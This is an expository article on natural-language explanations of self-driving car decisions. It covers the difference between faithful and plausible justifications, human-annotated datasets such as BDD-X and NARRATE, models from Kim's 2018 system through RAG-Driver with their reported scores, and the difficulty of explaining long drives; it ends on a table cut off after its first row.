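# Natural-language explanations of self-driving decisions, and the problem of explaining long drives without human labels

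## What an explanation of a driving decision is

A natural-language explanation of a driving decision is a short text about what a self-driving car is doing and why, for example "the car slows down because the light ahead is red". The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb et al., 2021) uses "explanation" more broadly, for any intelligible information that serves as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome, whether text, speech or a picture. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach et al., 2018) describes an early system that attached a sentence generator to a neural network that predicted how a car should accelerate and turn. Many newer driving models write the text themselves, just before they plan a path. In both designs, it is still unclear whether the text gives the real reason for a decision, and whether it can cover more than the few seconds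 of driving that the model has in view.

### From camera frames to a planned path

Engineers long built self-driving systems as a chain of modules, in which one detects objects, another works out where the car is, and others plan a path and operate the controls. Atakishiyev (2024) notes in *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* that the separate modules make such a system easier to explain and debug, though errors in one module pass on to the next. An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single neural network that learns from recorded driving.

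The controller that Kim and colleagues used samples a dashboard camera ten times a second, shrinks each frame to 90 by 160 pixels and stacks the latest four. A convolutional network, which scans images for patterns, turns the stack into a grid of 12 by 20 regions with 64 numbers for each. The controller gives each region a weight, takes the weighted sum of the regions, and combines it with readings such as the car's speed and with a running memory of earlier steps. It then produces two control commands, an acceleration and a change of course. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until the commands come close to what human drivers did in the recordings.

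Other models output a trajectory, which is a list of positions the car should reach at set times in the near future. *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* (Ben-Younes, Zablocki et al., 2020) uses a model of this type.

Neither procedure produces a reason. No unit in the network is labeled "red light", and whatever the network has learned about red lights is spread over many activations. The training signal doesn't supply a reason either, because it rewards the right amount of braking regardless of what caused it.

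Suppose a car brakes at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. The network may have responded to the light, the pedestrian or both, or perhaps to the brake lights of a car in the next lane, but the output is the same in every case. Ben-Younes and colleagues use a similar example to point out that a red light, crossing pedestrians and a stop sign all lead to the same braking, so the trajectory alone doesn't reveal the precise cause. Anyone who wants to know the cause has to examine earlier stages of the network or guess.

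### What the car does, why it does it, and whether that is true

An explanation of a car's braking has two parts: an action description ("the car stops") and a justification ("because the light is red"). The action description is easy to check against the car's speed readings. Nearly all the difficulty of the subject lies in the justification, because no sensor on the car records a reason.

Justifications differ in where they come from. Suppose a separate captioning model receives the video of the crossing, is told that the car braked, and writes "because a pedestrian is crossing". This is a rationalization, a justification made after the fact without access to what produced the action. It may still be a good reason to brake. An introspective explanation, by contrast, draws on the driving model's internal state. Kim and colleagues built one by encouraging the sentence generator to attend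 to the same image regions as the controller. Ben-Younes and colleagues give their explanation module only the planned trajectory and the driving network's intermediate features, not the camera images.

Linking an explanation model to the controller's attention can change the explanation it produces. In one clip shown by Kim and colleagues, the controller's attention was on a vehicle in front. Their introspective versions, which had this link, produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the version without it produced "because it's turning to the right".

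A justification can be good in two senses that people often confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation plausible if it convinces humans and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper is about language models, but its terms also apply to driving. Suppose the car at the crossing would still have braked without the pedestrian, and would have driven on if the light had been green. Then "because the light is red" is faithful and "because a pedestrian is crossing" is not, but a passenger who can see the pedestrian will readily accept the second explanation. The harm comes later, when that passenger expects the car to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing with no traffic light. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on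 it for a decision, and they give the example of a judge reading a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend.

An explanation can be introspective, meaning that it was generated from the controller's internal state, without being faithful, meaning true of the system. A generator with full access to that state can still write what people usually write about such scenes, because it learned its sentences from people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training texts are rationalizations by observers who watched the videos, and they say it is currently impossible to obtain a human account of what the controller was "thinking". Ben-Younes and colleagues explicitly assume that if a network learns to mimic a human driver, the reasons for its decisions coincide with the human's reasons. That may often hold, but imitation only makes the network's outputs match the driver's,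 and the crossing example shows how little an output reveals about its cause.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any claim that a model is interpretable by design still needs proof. They also reject asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, so researchers have to test faithfulness on the system itself, for example by changing the image or the text and checking whether the trajectory changes. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which kinds of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

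### Who wants an explanation, and why in words

How much a false reason matters depends on who receives it. Atakishiyev says an ordinary passenger may be content with one simple sentence. Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who collected explanations from experienced Australian drivers in *NARRATE*, add that passengers need to know both what the car is doing and why a manoeuvre suits the situation. A rationalization can serve if the aim is only to make passengers accept the car. Kim and colleagues agree, but they also want users to be able to anticipate what the car will do next, and a rationalization is less helpful for that.

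Engineers want explanations detailed enough to debug with. If the network at the crossing responded to another car's brake lights, the explanation "because the light is red" hides the fault from them.

The standard case for crash investigators is the "Molly problem", which Omeiza and colleagues take from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. The main clues would be what the car registered and which rules and signs it acted on. The survey also cites a call by the US National Transportation Safety Board for such vehicles to record event data better. An earlier paper by Atakishiyev and three co-authors, *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021), proposes that the car store a history of explanations alongside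 its actions, so that after a collision at an intersection without signals, investigators can work out which party made the wrong decision. This log is useful only if its explanations are faithful, because plausible but unfaithful ones could mislead investigators.

Before explanations were given in words, they were given as heat maps, which colour the parts of the camera image on which the network relied most. A heat map is also called a saliency map or, when it shows the network's own weights, an attention map. Engineers find these maps useful, but Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, consider them hard for ordinary passengers to understand. It is also easier to listen to a sentence on request than to replay a map while the car is moving. Heat maps also leave out the link between cause and action. At the crossing, a map might show one bright patch over the pedestrian and another over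 the light, without showing which made the car brake.

A heat map is not automatically faithful either. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues describe how Jain and Wallace argued from experiments that attention maps are not explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues themselves hold that the maps fail in some cases but are still useful, which seems a fair reason to keep them beside the text. A sentence can state the link that the map lacks, but it usually comes from an additional learned component, which can itself be wrong.

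### The models and the measurements

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and outputs text. A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs a planned path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as a = H(F(x)). Here x is the inputs (camera images, instructions, and the car's own speed and steering), F is a VLM that merges them into one internal representation, and H is the "head" that turns this representation into an action, a. The head may write the action as text, compute coordinates directly, or choose among candidate paths.

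The model in Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, is a recent example. It first writes reasoning text (a chain of thought), then a trajectory of 64 points at 0.1-second intervals, covering the next 6.4 seconds. Experiments are needed to test whether the text leads to the trajectory, as the order suggests.

The usual measure of a trajectory is the average displacement error, or ADE. If the model predicts positions p₁ to pₙ and the human driver in the recording passed through q₁ to qₙ at the same moments, then

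ADE = (1/n) × (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|),

the mean distance in metres between matching points. A plan that runs two metres behind the human driver at every point has an ADE of 2.

ADE is used in open-loop testing, which compares a model's predictions with a recorded drive. The model never controls the car, so the next frame comes from the recording however bad the last prediction was. In closed-loop testing, the model drives in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. If it brakes half a second late at the crossing, its ADE rises slightly in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the car may hit the pedestrian.

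For the text, the common automatic scores count words in common with a human-written reference:

- BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference.
- CIDEr makes a similar comparison and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset as a whole.

A model can score well on ADE and both text metrics even when its stated reason is unrelated to its driving, because none of these metrics compares the text with the system that produced the trajectory.

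### Reasons that lie minutes away

Everything so far concerned one manoeuvre, and people have also written explanations at that scale. In the London recordings described in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023), most of the explained action sequences last about three seconds. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues use 15 seconds of video for each event their drivers explained. Videos in BDD-X, the dataset that Kim's group collected, last about 40 seconds, but each contains three or four actions that are explained separately. Machine-written explanations don't cover longer stretches of driving either. For *Poutine* (2025), a VLM wrote the explanations from three camera frames from the last second, the past four seconds of the car's path and the next five seconds of it.

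Such a segment is long enough to show why a car stops at a red light, but not why it keeps to 50 km/h on an empty road because of a sign it passed three minutes ago. It also cannot show why a car moves into the right-hand lane, with nothing in its way, when its exit is a minute ahead. The segment does not contain the true reason in these cases, so a model that has to give one will tend to give something visible instead. In a long sequence, which can last from tens of seconds to a whole trip, one event may also be the reason for another. For example, a car that took a detour may join a queue late and therefore stop short of a junction that it would otherwise have cleared.

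Part of the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Yan and colleagues calculate it for a car with four cameras, ten frames a second and 200 tokens (the units of input the model processes) per image. A 0.4-second video comes to 3,200 tokens, and a four-second video to 32,000. The computation for attention grows with the square of the input length, so the longer video requires a hundred times as much. At the same rate, one minute of video would take 480,000 tokens.

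Explaining driving decisions requires more memory than making them. Yan and colleagues reasonably argue that a memory of around ten seconds is largely enough for driving in the scenarios they study, because objects on the road come and go within seconds while the task stays the same. They make an exception for rules such as speed limits, which can matter "for minutes to hours". A car can obey a limit by storing only the number 50, but to justify its speed it must also have kept a record of the sign. A crash investigator, too, may have to go back well beyond ten seconds to find the mistake that mattered.

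The other part of the obstacle is that hardly anyone has written explanations at this scale. Data are scarce even for short clips because annotation is expensive (*RAG-Driver*, 2024). To explain longer stretches, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues used one-minute sequences from drives of 3 to 13 minutes in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), and they described sequential settings as rather unexplored for their type of model. Three years later, Yan and colleagues found no public driving dataset with written notes of what a model should remember from earlier in a drive, and had to make their own. There are therefore almost no written explanations of whole trips for training a model in the usual way, and no reference text for computing BLEU and CIDEr scores.

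## Collecting explanations from people

Kim and colleagues collected the BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation) dataset in 2018. Several groups have trained models on it, and researchers who build newer datasets usually compare theirs with it. Paid annotators wrote its explanations based on short videos of strangers' driving.

### How crowd workers annotated BDD-X

The videos come from a larger collection of dashcam recordings, mostly of city driving, by day and night and in all kinds of weather. Kim and colleagues hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only people who knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test, and they inspected some of the work by hand.

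Each worker received one video and imagined being a driving instructor. They looked for the driver's actions, especially changes in behaviour, and could pause, rewind or skip forward. For every action, they marked the start and end times and typed what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. One worker described a move into the left lane and explained that a school bus ahead was stopping. In early trials, Kim's group found that separate boxes helped people understand the task and do it better.

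Annotators who can skip ahead in the video may explain a driver's decision using events the driver hadn't yet seen. For example, a driver who brakes for a cyclist at the kerb doesn't know whether the cyclist will cross, but the annotator may have watched the crossing before writing the reason.

The result is 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, 77 hours in all, with over 26,000 annotated actions. That averages 3.7 actions per video, or roughly one every 11 seconds.

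The workers worked only from the video, and their vocabulary reflects this. The most frequent words in the justifications are "traffic" (7,486 times), "light" (6,116) and "red" (3,979), and none of the top thirty refers to a route or a destination. Workers had to infer any driver's intentions they wrote about. One explained that a car slowed beside a row of parked cars because there was nowhere to park, which is a sensible guess, but the driver may have been looking for a house number.

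### How far two annotators agree

To check the annotations, Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 videos. In 72% of these videos, the two workers' counts of actions differed by less than three. This test is lenient because a typical video has only three or four actions.

Agreement on timing was measured by temporal intersection over union, which is the time that both workers marked divided by the time that at least one of them marked. It is 1 for identical intervals and 0 for intervals that don't overlap. The average was 0.63, about the same as for two ten-second intervals that start 2.3 seconds apart.

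They then compared the texts in the pairs of intervals that scored above 0.5, using CIDEr, the word-overlap score that gives more weight to rare phrases. Action descriptions scored 142.60, compared with 39.40 for randomly chosen pairs. Justifications scored 97.49, compared with 28.39.

People who agree on why a car acted may still word their justifications differently, so the scores are only weak evidence that people agree on what a car does but disagree on why. Justifications use a vocabulary of 1,668 words, against 906 for descriptions, which gives people more ways to phrase the same reason. "Because the light is red" and "since the signal hasn't changed", for example, share almost no words. Compared with random pairs, the two kinds of text do about equally well, at 3.6 times the random score for descriptions and 3.4 times for justifications.

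Kim and colleagues also examined 165 cases in which both workers had written exactly the same action description, usually for a common action such as slowing down. The two workers' justifications scored 200.72 against each other. When the researchers replaced one of the two with a justification from a different video that had the same action description, the score was still 136.72. So a person who had never seen the video, and knew only that the car slowed down, could score about two thirds as high as a second worker by giving a stock reason, and a model can do the same.

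High agreement would not settle the matter anyway, because it shows only that two observers made the same guess about the driver.

### Asking the driver

Kim and colleagues expected it to be hard, "if at all possible", to have drivers report a reason for everything they do. Commentary driving, a technique from driver training, comes close to this. The driver says aloud what they see and intend to do. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, had an advanced driving instructor do this in London, in a car fitted with microphones, cameras and a laser scanner. They analysed three one-hour videos containing 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

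The instructor usually spoke in the same order. He first said what kind of road user he saw, what it was doing and where it was. He then gave his plan, sometimes with the traffic rule behind it. Once the car was moving steadily again, he made general remarks about things like the road layout or the buildings.

He gave some reasons that no observer could have supplied. At one point he held back because his vehicle was large, and added that "if I were on a little sports car, I might do it". He also described what would have happened if he had acted differently, such as getting stuck behind another vehicle after going around a bus. Early in the ride he stated his lane preference and how he used his mirrors. Such a preference can partly explain a lane change forty minutes later, but an annotator who sees only a short clip of the lane change cannot know about it.

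But commentary does not directly record a driver's thoughts. The instructor sometimes announced a plan only during or after the manoeuvre, and Omeiza and colleagues cite psychological research showing that experts find it hard to explain their own actions. They worked with only one driver, and they warn that such studies are expensive and difficult to set up.

Little of this kind of speech has been used to train models. For the SAX dataset, which came out of the same research project, annotators labelled the road users in the video and marked how much each had influenced the driver, relying partly on the commentary. A program then turned the labels into standard sentences. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* gives the example "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane", where "ego" means the recording car. The sentences use only 34 different words. The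 491 sequences last about three seconds each, so they cover about 25 minutes of the 9.5 hours of driving.

Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues kept the drivers' own words in NARRATE. Thirty-five people each drove for about 40 minutes on a set route through Brisbane, with a researcher in the front passenger seat and an engineer in the back. The drivers commented unprompted on 804 of the 2,050 events, and the researcher asked about another 385 once the action was over. The engineer put off the remaining 861, or 42%, because discussing them at the wheel would have been unsafe or impractical. Only 13% of these deferred events have any explanation recorded during the drive, so live commentary is sparse when the driver is busiest.

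After the drive, participants watched clips of the deferred events and of events they had explained too briefly. They answered up to four questions: what they did, why, what they had noticed and what could have happened otherwise. A driver explaining a replay is partly an observer, but can also draw on memory.

The reasons in NARRATE look different from those in BDD-X. Annotators classed 18% of the events as lane changes to prepare for the route ahead, and 15% as keeping to the speed limit. A short clip often doesn't show reasons of these kinds. A further 9% were decisions not to do something, such as not changing lane, whereas BDD-X workers started from something the car had visibly done. The set route and the navigation display probably made remarks about the route more common than they would be on a drive to work, but these remarks still show how much an observer with only a dashcam video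 can miss.

### Other human-annotated datasets

Researchers have collected several other datasets of driving videos with human labels, and often describe all of these datasets as containing explanations. However, the labeling instructions differ a good deal, and some did not require annotators to explain why the car acted as it did.

Annotators for the Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD) described what the driver was doing and what the driver should pay attention to. Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) wanted a car that could take advice, so in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* they turned the action descriptions into commands such as "Go straight and stop at an intersection". An annotator might mention a pedestrian with a stroller, but did not have to say whether the pedestrian was why the driver stopped.

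*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset that replaces free text with a fixed menu of four actions and 21 reasons. This removes differences in wording and makes the labels easy to learn from. But workers marked every action possible in the scene, including ones the driver did not take. For left and right turns and lane changes, most of the reasons on the menu are reasons the car cannot make the move. The labels therefore describe what a scene permits and give little information about why the driver chose a particular action.

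Two more datasets contain reasons why an object matters. Malla, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *DRAMA*, cut 91 hours of Tokyo driving down to 17,785 two-second scenes in which the driver braked, and had annotators pick out one risky object and explain the risk. Park, Lee and colleagues, in *VLAAD*, argue that two seconds is too short to understand a scene. It is certainly too short to show the events that led up to the scene.

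*Rank2Tell* (Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) addressed the problem of hindsight by showing annotators only the four seconds before the frame they were labelling, along with the car's speed and an arrow showing which way it would leave the intersection. Five people annotated each clip. They rated the importance of objects as high, medium, low or none, and wrote a reason for each object they considered important. They nearly always agreed on what a driver could ignore. Among objects whose most common rating was "high", at least three of the five gave that rating in 88% of cases, but all five did in only 28%.

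The question-and-answer datasets mix human and machine writing. For *LingoQA* (2023), Marcu, Chen and colleagues had driving operators write brief notes on events, such as a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and used GPT-3.5 to expand the notes into questions and answers. *DriveLM* (2023) combines real recordings annotated by people with a machine-made part from a simulator. According to *SimpleLLM4AD* (2024), people wrote the answers for the real recordings about what other road users will do and what the car should do, while some of the perception questions came from existing labels.

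| Dataset | Clip length | Who writes | What the writer gives a reason for |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | about 40 s | crowd workers | each action of the driver |
| NARRATE | 15 s | the drivers themselves | their own action, or not acting |
| HAD | about 20 s | observers | nothing |
| BDD-OIA | 5 s | crowd workers, from a menu | possible and impossible actions |
| DRAMA | 2 s | observers | why an object is a risk |
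| Rank2Tell | about 20 s | five observers per clip | why an object is important |
| LingoQA | 4 s | driving operators and annotators, expanded by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | the action, in some of the questions |
| DriveLM, human part | single frames from 20 s scenes | annotators | the planned action |

The clips are short even when they were cut from long recordings. HAD's clips come from the Honda driving dataset, which Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues described in *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (2018). The dataset holds 104 hours of driving in sessions that average about 45 minutes. Annotators labelled the uncut sessions, but with categories of behaviour and cause instead of sentences.

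LingoQA comes closer still to a written account of a long drive. For one part of it, annotators captioned every second of three 30-minute drives, including the driver's actions and the justifications for them. But Marcu and colleagues used these captions for questions about four-second clips, and captioning each second is different from explaining how earlier events in a drive led to later ones.

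### What more money would buy

Careless labels are the problem that money would fix most easily. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a BDD-OIA example labeled "traffic light is green" with no traffic light in the image. The paper's method uses only the last frame of each clip, so the light may have been visible earlier, but the example also lacks any reason for stopping. Repeated checking catches such faults. For their test set, Marcu and colleagues collected two answers to each of 500 questions, reviewed them by hand, and had people answer the disputed questions twice more. They did this for only 100 clips, while their training data has about 28,000.

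A larger budget can also cover more driving, up to a point. BDD-X has about 340 explained actions per hour of video. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues note that the pool of recordings for pre-training Alpamayo-R1, a recent driving VLA, contains 80,000 hours. Covering that pool at the BDD-X rate would take some 27 million explanations. A large company could pay for a useful fraction of these, but it could not collect explanations as fast as its fleet records new driving.

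More money would only partly solve the problem of observers guessing at a driver's reasons. It can pay for instrumented cars and for drivers who talk as they drive, as in Brisbane. Giving observers the planned route would be cheaper, and the arrows in Rank2Tell do this on a small scale. But drivers still wouldn't be fully aware of why they braked, or able to speak safely during a difficult merge.

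Each explanation covers only a single event, and it is harder to judge whether spending more money would remove this limit, because nobody seems to have seriously tried. Researchers could pay people to watch a half-hour drive and explain it as a whole, but this would be a different kind of work. At one action every 11 seconds, half an hour contains about 160 actions, and so nearly 13,000 pairs in which an earlier action might have contributed to a later one. Most of these pairs are irrelevant, but annotators would have to notice the few that matter. Researchers would first have to design the task, and they would need a new way to measure whether two annotators had noticed the same pairs.

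People cannot report how a neural controller reached a decision, however much is spent on collecting explanations. An instructor could ride in a self-driving car and comment on every stop, but those comments would still be an observer's guesses.

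## Training a model on annotated clips

Annotators explain a human driver's actions as observers, but a self-driving model trained on their sentences has to explain its own actions. Kim and colleagues gave their text generator the controls that the controller had predicted, and most versions of the generator also had to attend to the same parts of the image as the controller. Later groups raised the scores on BDD-X considerably, but none of the models below kept this attention requirement.

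### The controller and its attention

The controller's later layers receive the image only as a weighted sum of its 240 regions. With xᵢ for the vector that describes region i and αᵢ for its attention weight (the weights add up to 1), the sum is

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀.

A region with a weight near zero therefore has almost no effect on the controls at that moment, but a region can also have a high weight without changing the output. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a causal filter removed such regions, cutting the highlighted pixels by about 60%. They left the filter for future work.

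At each time step, training adds the following to the controller's loss:

(a − â)² + (c − ĉ)² + λH(α)

Here a and c are the human driver's acceleration and change of course, and â and ĉ are the controller's predictions. H(α) is the entropy of the weights, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ. It is about 5.5 when all 240 regions have equal weight and zero when one region has all the weight. A larger λ pushes the controller to rely on fewer regions, which makes its attention map easier to read.

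### Connecting the text to the controller

Kim's group trained the controller first, froze it, and then trained the generator, so the annotators' sentences did not affect how the model drives. The generator is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and it writes one word at a time. Its inputs are the image information from each frame and the predicted acceleration and change of course. For each word, it assigns weights to the frames of the clip, so different words can depend on different moments. It writes the action description, a separator and the justification as one sequence. Training raises the probability of the words the annotator used.

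Under strong alignment, the generator receives the controller's weighted sums y, and its own attention covers only frames, not image regions. If the controller gave the pedestrian's region no weight, the generator gets almost no information from that region.

Under weak alignment, the generator computes its own weights βᵢ, and training penalises it when they differ from the controller's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, summed over frames:

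D(α‖β) = Σᵢ αᵢ (log αᵢ − log βᵢ)

Suppose there are only two regions, and the controller puts 0.9 of its weight on the traffic light and 0.1 on the pedestrian. If the generator uses the same weights, the divergence is 0. If it splits its weight evenly, the divergence is 0.37, and if it reverses the controller's weights, it is 1.76. Each term is multiplied by the controller's weight, so the divergence increases most when the generator puts little weight on a region the controller relied on. Putting some weight elsewhere increases it only modestly.

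Kim and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty and called it a rationalization. This version still receives the predicted controls and applies its own attention to the controller's image features, so it has more access to the controller than an outside observer does. Comparing the two versions therefore tests the attention link but does not show how much those other connections contribute.

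Even perfectly matched maps would only show that the two networks use the same regions. A single region may contain both a pedestrian and the brake lights of a car behind them, so the controller could respond to the brake lights while the generator describes the pedestrian.

### What alignment gained, and what it cost

Kim and colleagues scored the justifications with CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr. The score rose from 61.99 without alignment to 69.52 with weak alignment. But the two versions also explain different controllers. The unaligned version was trained with λ = 0 and the best aligned version with λ = 100, so the aligned version's controller had much sparser attention.

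| λ | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error (degrees) | CIDEr-D of justifications, strong alignment | CIDEr-D of justifications, weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 | 62.24 | 64.19 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 | 63.36 | 68.56 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 | 66.09 | 69.52 |
| 1000 | 5.02 | 6.94 | not reported | not reported |

At λ = 0, weak alignment adds only 2.2 points to the unaligned score. The other 5.3 points came with the sparser attention, and without an unaligned run at λ = 100, it is unclear whether they depend on alignment. Kim's group reports one score per setting and doesn't measure variation between training runs. Ben-Younes and colleagues later trained a different model three times on the same dataset and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 2.2-point gap could therefore be chance, although all six aligned versions beat the unaligned one, which is some evidence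 that alignment helps.

The sparser attention made the driving worse. Raising λ from 0 to 100 increased the acceleration error by 17% and the course error by 2%. At λ = 1000 the acceleration error more than doubled. An engineer would have to decide whether a more readable attention map is worth a less accurate controller. The controller was not very accurate to begin with, since an average error of 2.29 m/s² is comparable to ordinary braking.

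Access to the predicted controls may have mattered more than alignment. A captioning model that used attention over both regions and frames but did not receive the controls scored 52.74. The unaligned generator, which did receive them, scored about nine points higher, though the two models may differ in other ways.

Kim and colleagues then had people judge justifications for 250 randomly chosen intervals. Each justification had three raters and passed if at least two considered it correct. The pass rates were 64.0% (160 intervals) without alignment, 62.4% (156) with strong alignment and 66.0% (165) with weak alignment.

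Weak alignment beat no alignment by five intervals out of 250. Even if those were the only intervals on which the two versions differed, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in sixteen. The versions almost certainly disagreed on more intervals, in both directions, which makes the lead even weaker evidence. The ratings don't support a ranking of the three versions, but they do support the claim that people accept a little under two thirds of the justifications from this kind of model, compared with more than 90% of its action descriptions.

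Kim and colleagues offer a guess about why strong alignment did worst with the raters. A controller may give weight to a place where a stop sign could be, even when there is none and the car drives on. That place matters to the decision, but a generator restricted to it may explain the decision poorly. If the guess is right, tying an explanation more closely to what the controller gives weight to can make it less convincing.

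Neither test measures faithfulness, because the reference sentences describe the human driver. Suppose the controller responds to a gap in traffic and wrongly predicts acceleration at a red light. If the generator produces a sentence that correctly gives the gap as the reason, it will score badly, since the annotator wrote "because the light is red". Kim and colleagues describe the gain from alignment as a gain in plausibility.

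### BEEF: combining the decision with the scene

BEEF, the model that Ben-Younes and colleagues built in 2020, has no attention alignment. Its explanation module combines two vectors from inside the driving network. The vector m represents the decision, for example the planned positions of the car, and v represents the scene as an intermediate layer encodes it. In the simplest form of the method, each possible explanation i receives the score

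sᵢ = mᵀTᵢv,

where Tᵢ is a table of learned weights with one entry for every pair of a number in m and a number in v. This lets the module learn that "the car is stopping" and "there is something red above the road" together point to a red light, even if neither does so alone. The full table would be large, so BEEF uses a compressed version called BLOCK.

Ben-Younes and colleagues first tested this on the Honda driving dataset, where the module only had to choose a cause from a fixed list. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 if a model ranks every frame that shows a cause above every frame that doesn't. BEEF reached 50.96, against 48.39 for a version that used only the driving network's last layer of image features. It had the same driving error as the network without an explanation module. For individual causes, BEEF scored 81.94 on red lights but only 27.19 on crossing pedestrians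 and 12.18 on parked vehicles.

For BDD-X, they replaced the fixed list with a sentence generator and took the decision vector from the network's last layer. The justifications scored 97.31, nearly 28 points more than Kim's best version. The intermediate layer alone scored 83.46 and the last layer alone 92.08, both higher than Kim's model. Combining the two layers added only about five points to the last layer's score, so most of the gain over Kim probably came from something else. The driving network was also different, and a better video network is a likely reason.

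The same experiments included a baseline that outputs "because the light is red" for every clip. It scored 59.50, only 2.5 points below Kim's unaligned model and above a trained captioning model.

Ben-Younes and colleagues also checked 34 explanations from seven random test videos by hand and judged 29 correct. The failures they listed mentioned traffic lights or, in one case, slow traffic that wasn't there. But eight of the 34 were the same sentence, "because the road is clear". The model gave this explanation for a car that, according to the annotator, was avoiding another car in front on the left. The listed failures don't include this kind of answer, so the researchers seem to have counted it as correct, although it doesn't explain why the car moved over.

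### ADAPT: training the driver and the captions together

In Kim's model, the generator used image features that the network had learned only for control. Jin and colleagues argue that such features are not ideal for writing captions. They train their 2023 model, ADAPT, on control and captioning together. A video transformer turns 32 frames into a shared representation. One output head uses it to predict speed and course, and another uses it to write the action description and the justification. The loss is the sum of the two heads' errors, so the annotators' sentences also affect the features used for driving.

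ADAPT's justifications scored 102.6 with the control head and 89.7 without it. When Jin and colleagues instead gave a captioning model the recorded control signals as an additional input, it scored 97.2, so learning to predict the controls helped more than receiving them. Writing the action description also helped, since a version trained only on justifications scored 94.4.

The number of frames had a larger effect than any of these changes. Justifications scored 62.9 with two frames per clip, 83.7 with eight, 91.5 with sixteen and 102.6 with thirty-two, while training time rose from 294 to 797 minutes. Action descriptions improved much less, from 227.7 to 247.5. Two frames are usually enough to show that a car is slowing down, but the reason may be visible only briefly. The experiment varied how many frames the model sampled from each clip, not clip length, so it doesn't show what a longer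 history would add.

Joint training weakened the connection between the text and the controls. In Kim's model, the text generator receives the predicted controls. ADAPT's text and control heads share an encoder but can run independently, and the text head doesn't receive the control head's output. The text head could therefore produce "the car stops" while the control head predicts a higher speed, although the shared features should make this uncommon.

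Human raters accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's justifications and 66.0% of Kim's, but these figures are not directly comparable. Jin and colleagues showed their raters the annotator's action description next to each generated justification, whereas Kim's raters saw the justification without a description. When ADAPT generated both the description and the justification, raters accepted 82.7% of the full sentences.

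### DriveGPT4 and RAG-Driver: adding a language model

*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds its system around a large language model, LLaMA 2. A video encoder converts eight frames into tokens that the language model can process alongside words. The model then answers questions about what the car is doing, why, and what its next speed and turning angle will be. It outputs these numbers as text.

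The training data included 16,000 questions and answers adapted from BDD-X. ChatGPT wrote another 40,000 from the annotators' sentences, the control signals and the positions of detected objects, without access to the images. Xu and colleagues also added 223,000 general examples about images and videos. Without these general examples, the CIDEr score for the whole sentence dropped from 99.10 to 76.51.

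DriveGPT4's justifications scored 98.71, against 80.00 for ADAPT on the same test. However, Xu and colleagues limited ADAPT to eight frames because their own model would have needed too much computation to handle 32. They also removed clips in which the control signals and the annotator's text disagreed. The result suggests that the language model helps when both models see the same number of frames, but not that DriveGPT4 beats ADAPT with all 32.

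Xu and colleagues also divided the test clips by difficulty. The whole sentence scored 113.20 on easy clips, such as those of a car parked or driving straight ahead, and 57.29 on hard ones, such as those with turns or changing traffic lights. Two thirds of the clips were easy, so the average mostly reflects situations in which passengers least need an explanation.

*RAG-Driver* (2024) gives the model examples from other drives before it answers. A search engine finds the two most similar clips in the BDD-X training set, and the model receives them with their control signals and human explanations. The search engine learned to place clips close together if annotators had described them in similar words, so similarity doesn't depend only on how the images look.

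The justifications scored 109.1 with the retrieved examples and 58.9 without them. When the examples were retrieved by visual similarity alone, the score was 83.1. In the sample that *RAG-Driver* uses to illustrate the method, the retrieved clip's justification, "Because traffic has stopped in front", is also the correct answer for the new clip, so copying it would be enough. A copied justification may well fit the new scene, but the annotator wrote it about a different car.

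The model was also tested on 58 items from London, based on videos narrated by a professional driving instructor. Its justification score fell to 17.1, and ADAPT's fell to 8.6. Both the roads and the way of speaking were new to the models, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

| Model | Frames per clip | CIDEr, action descriptions | CIDEr, justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's model, weak alignment (2018) | varies | 215.8 | 69.5 |
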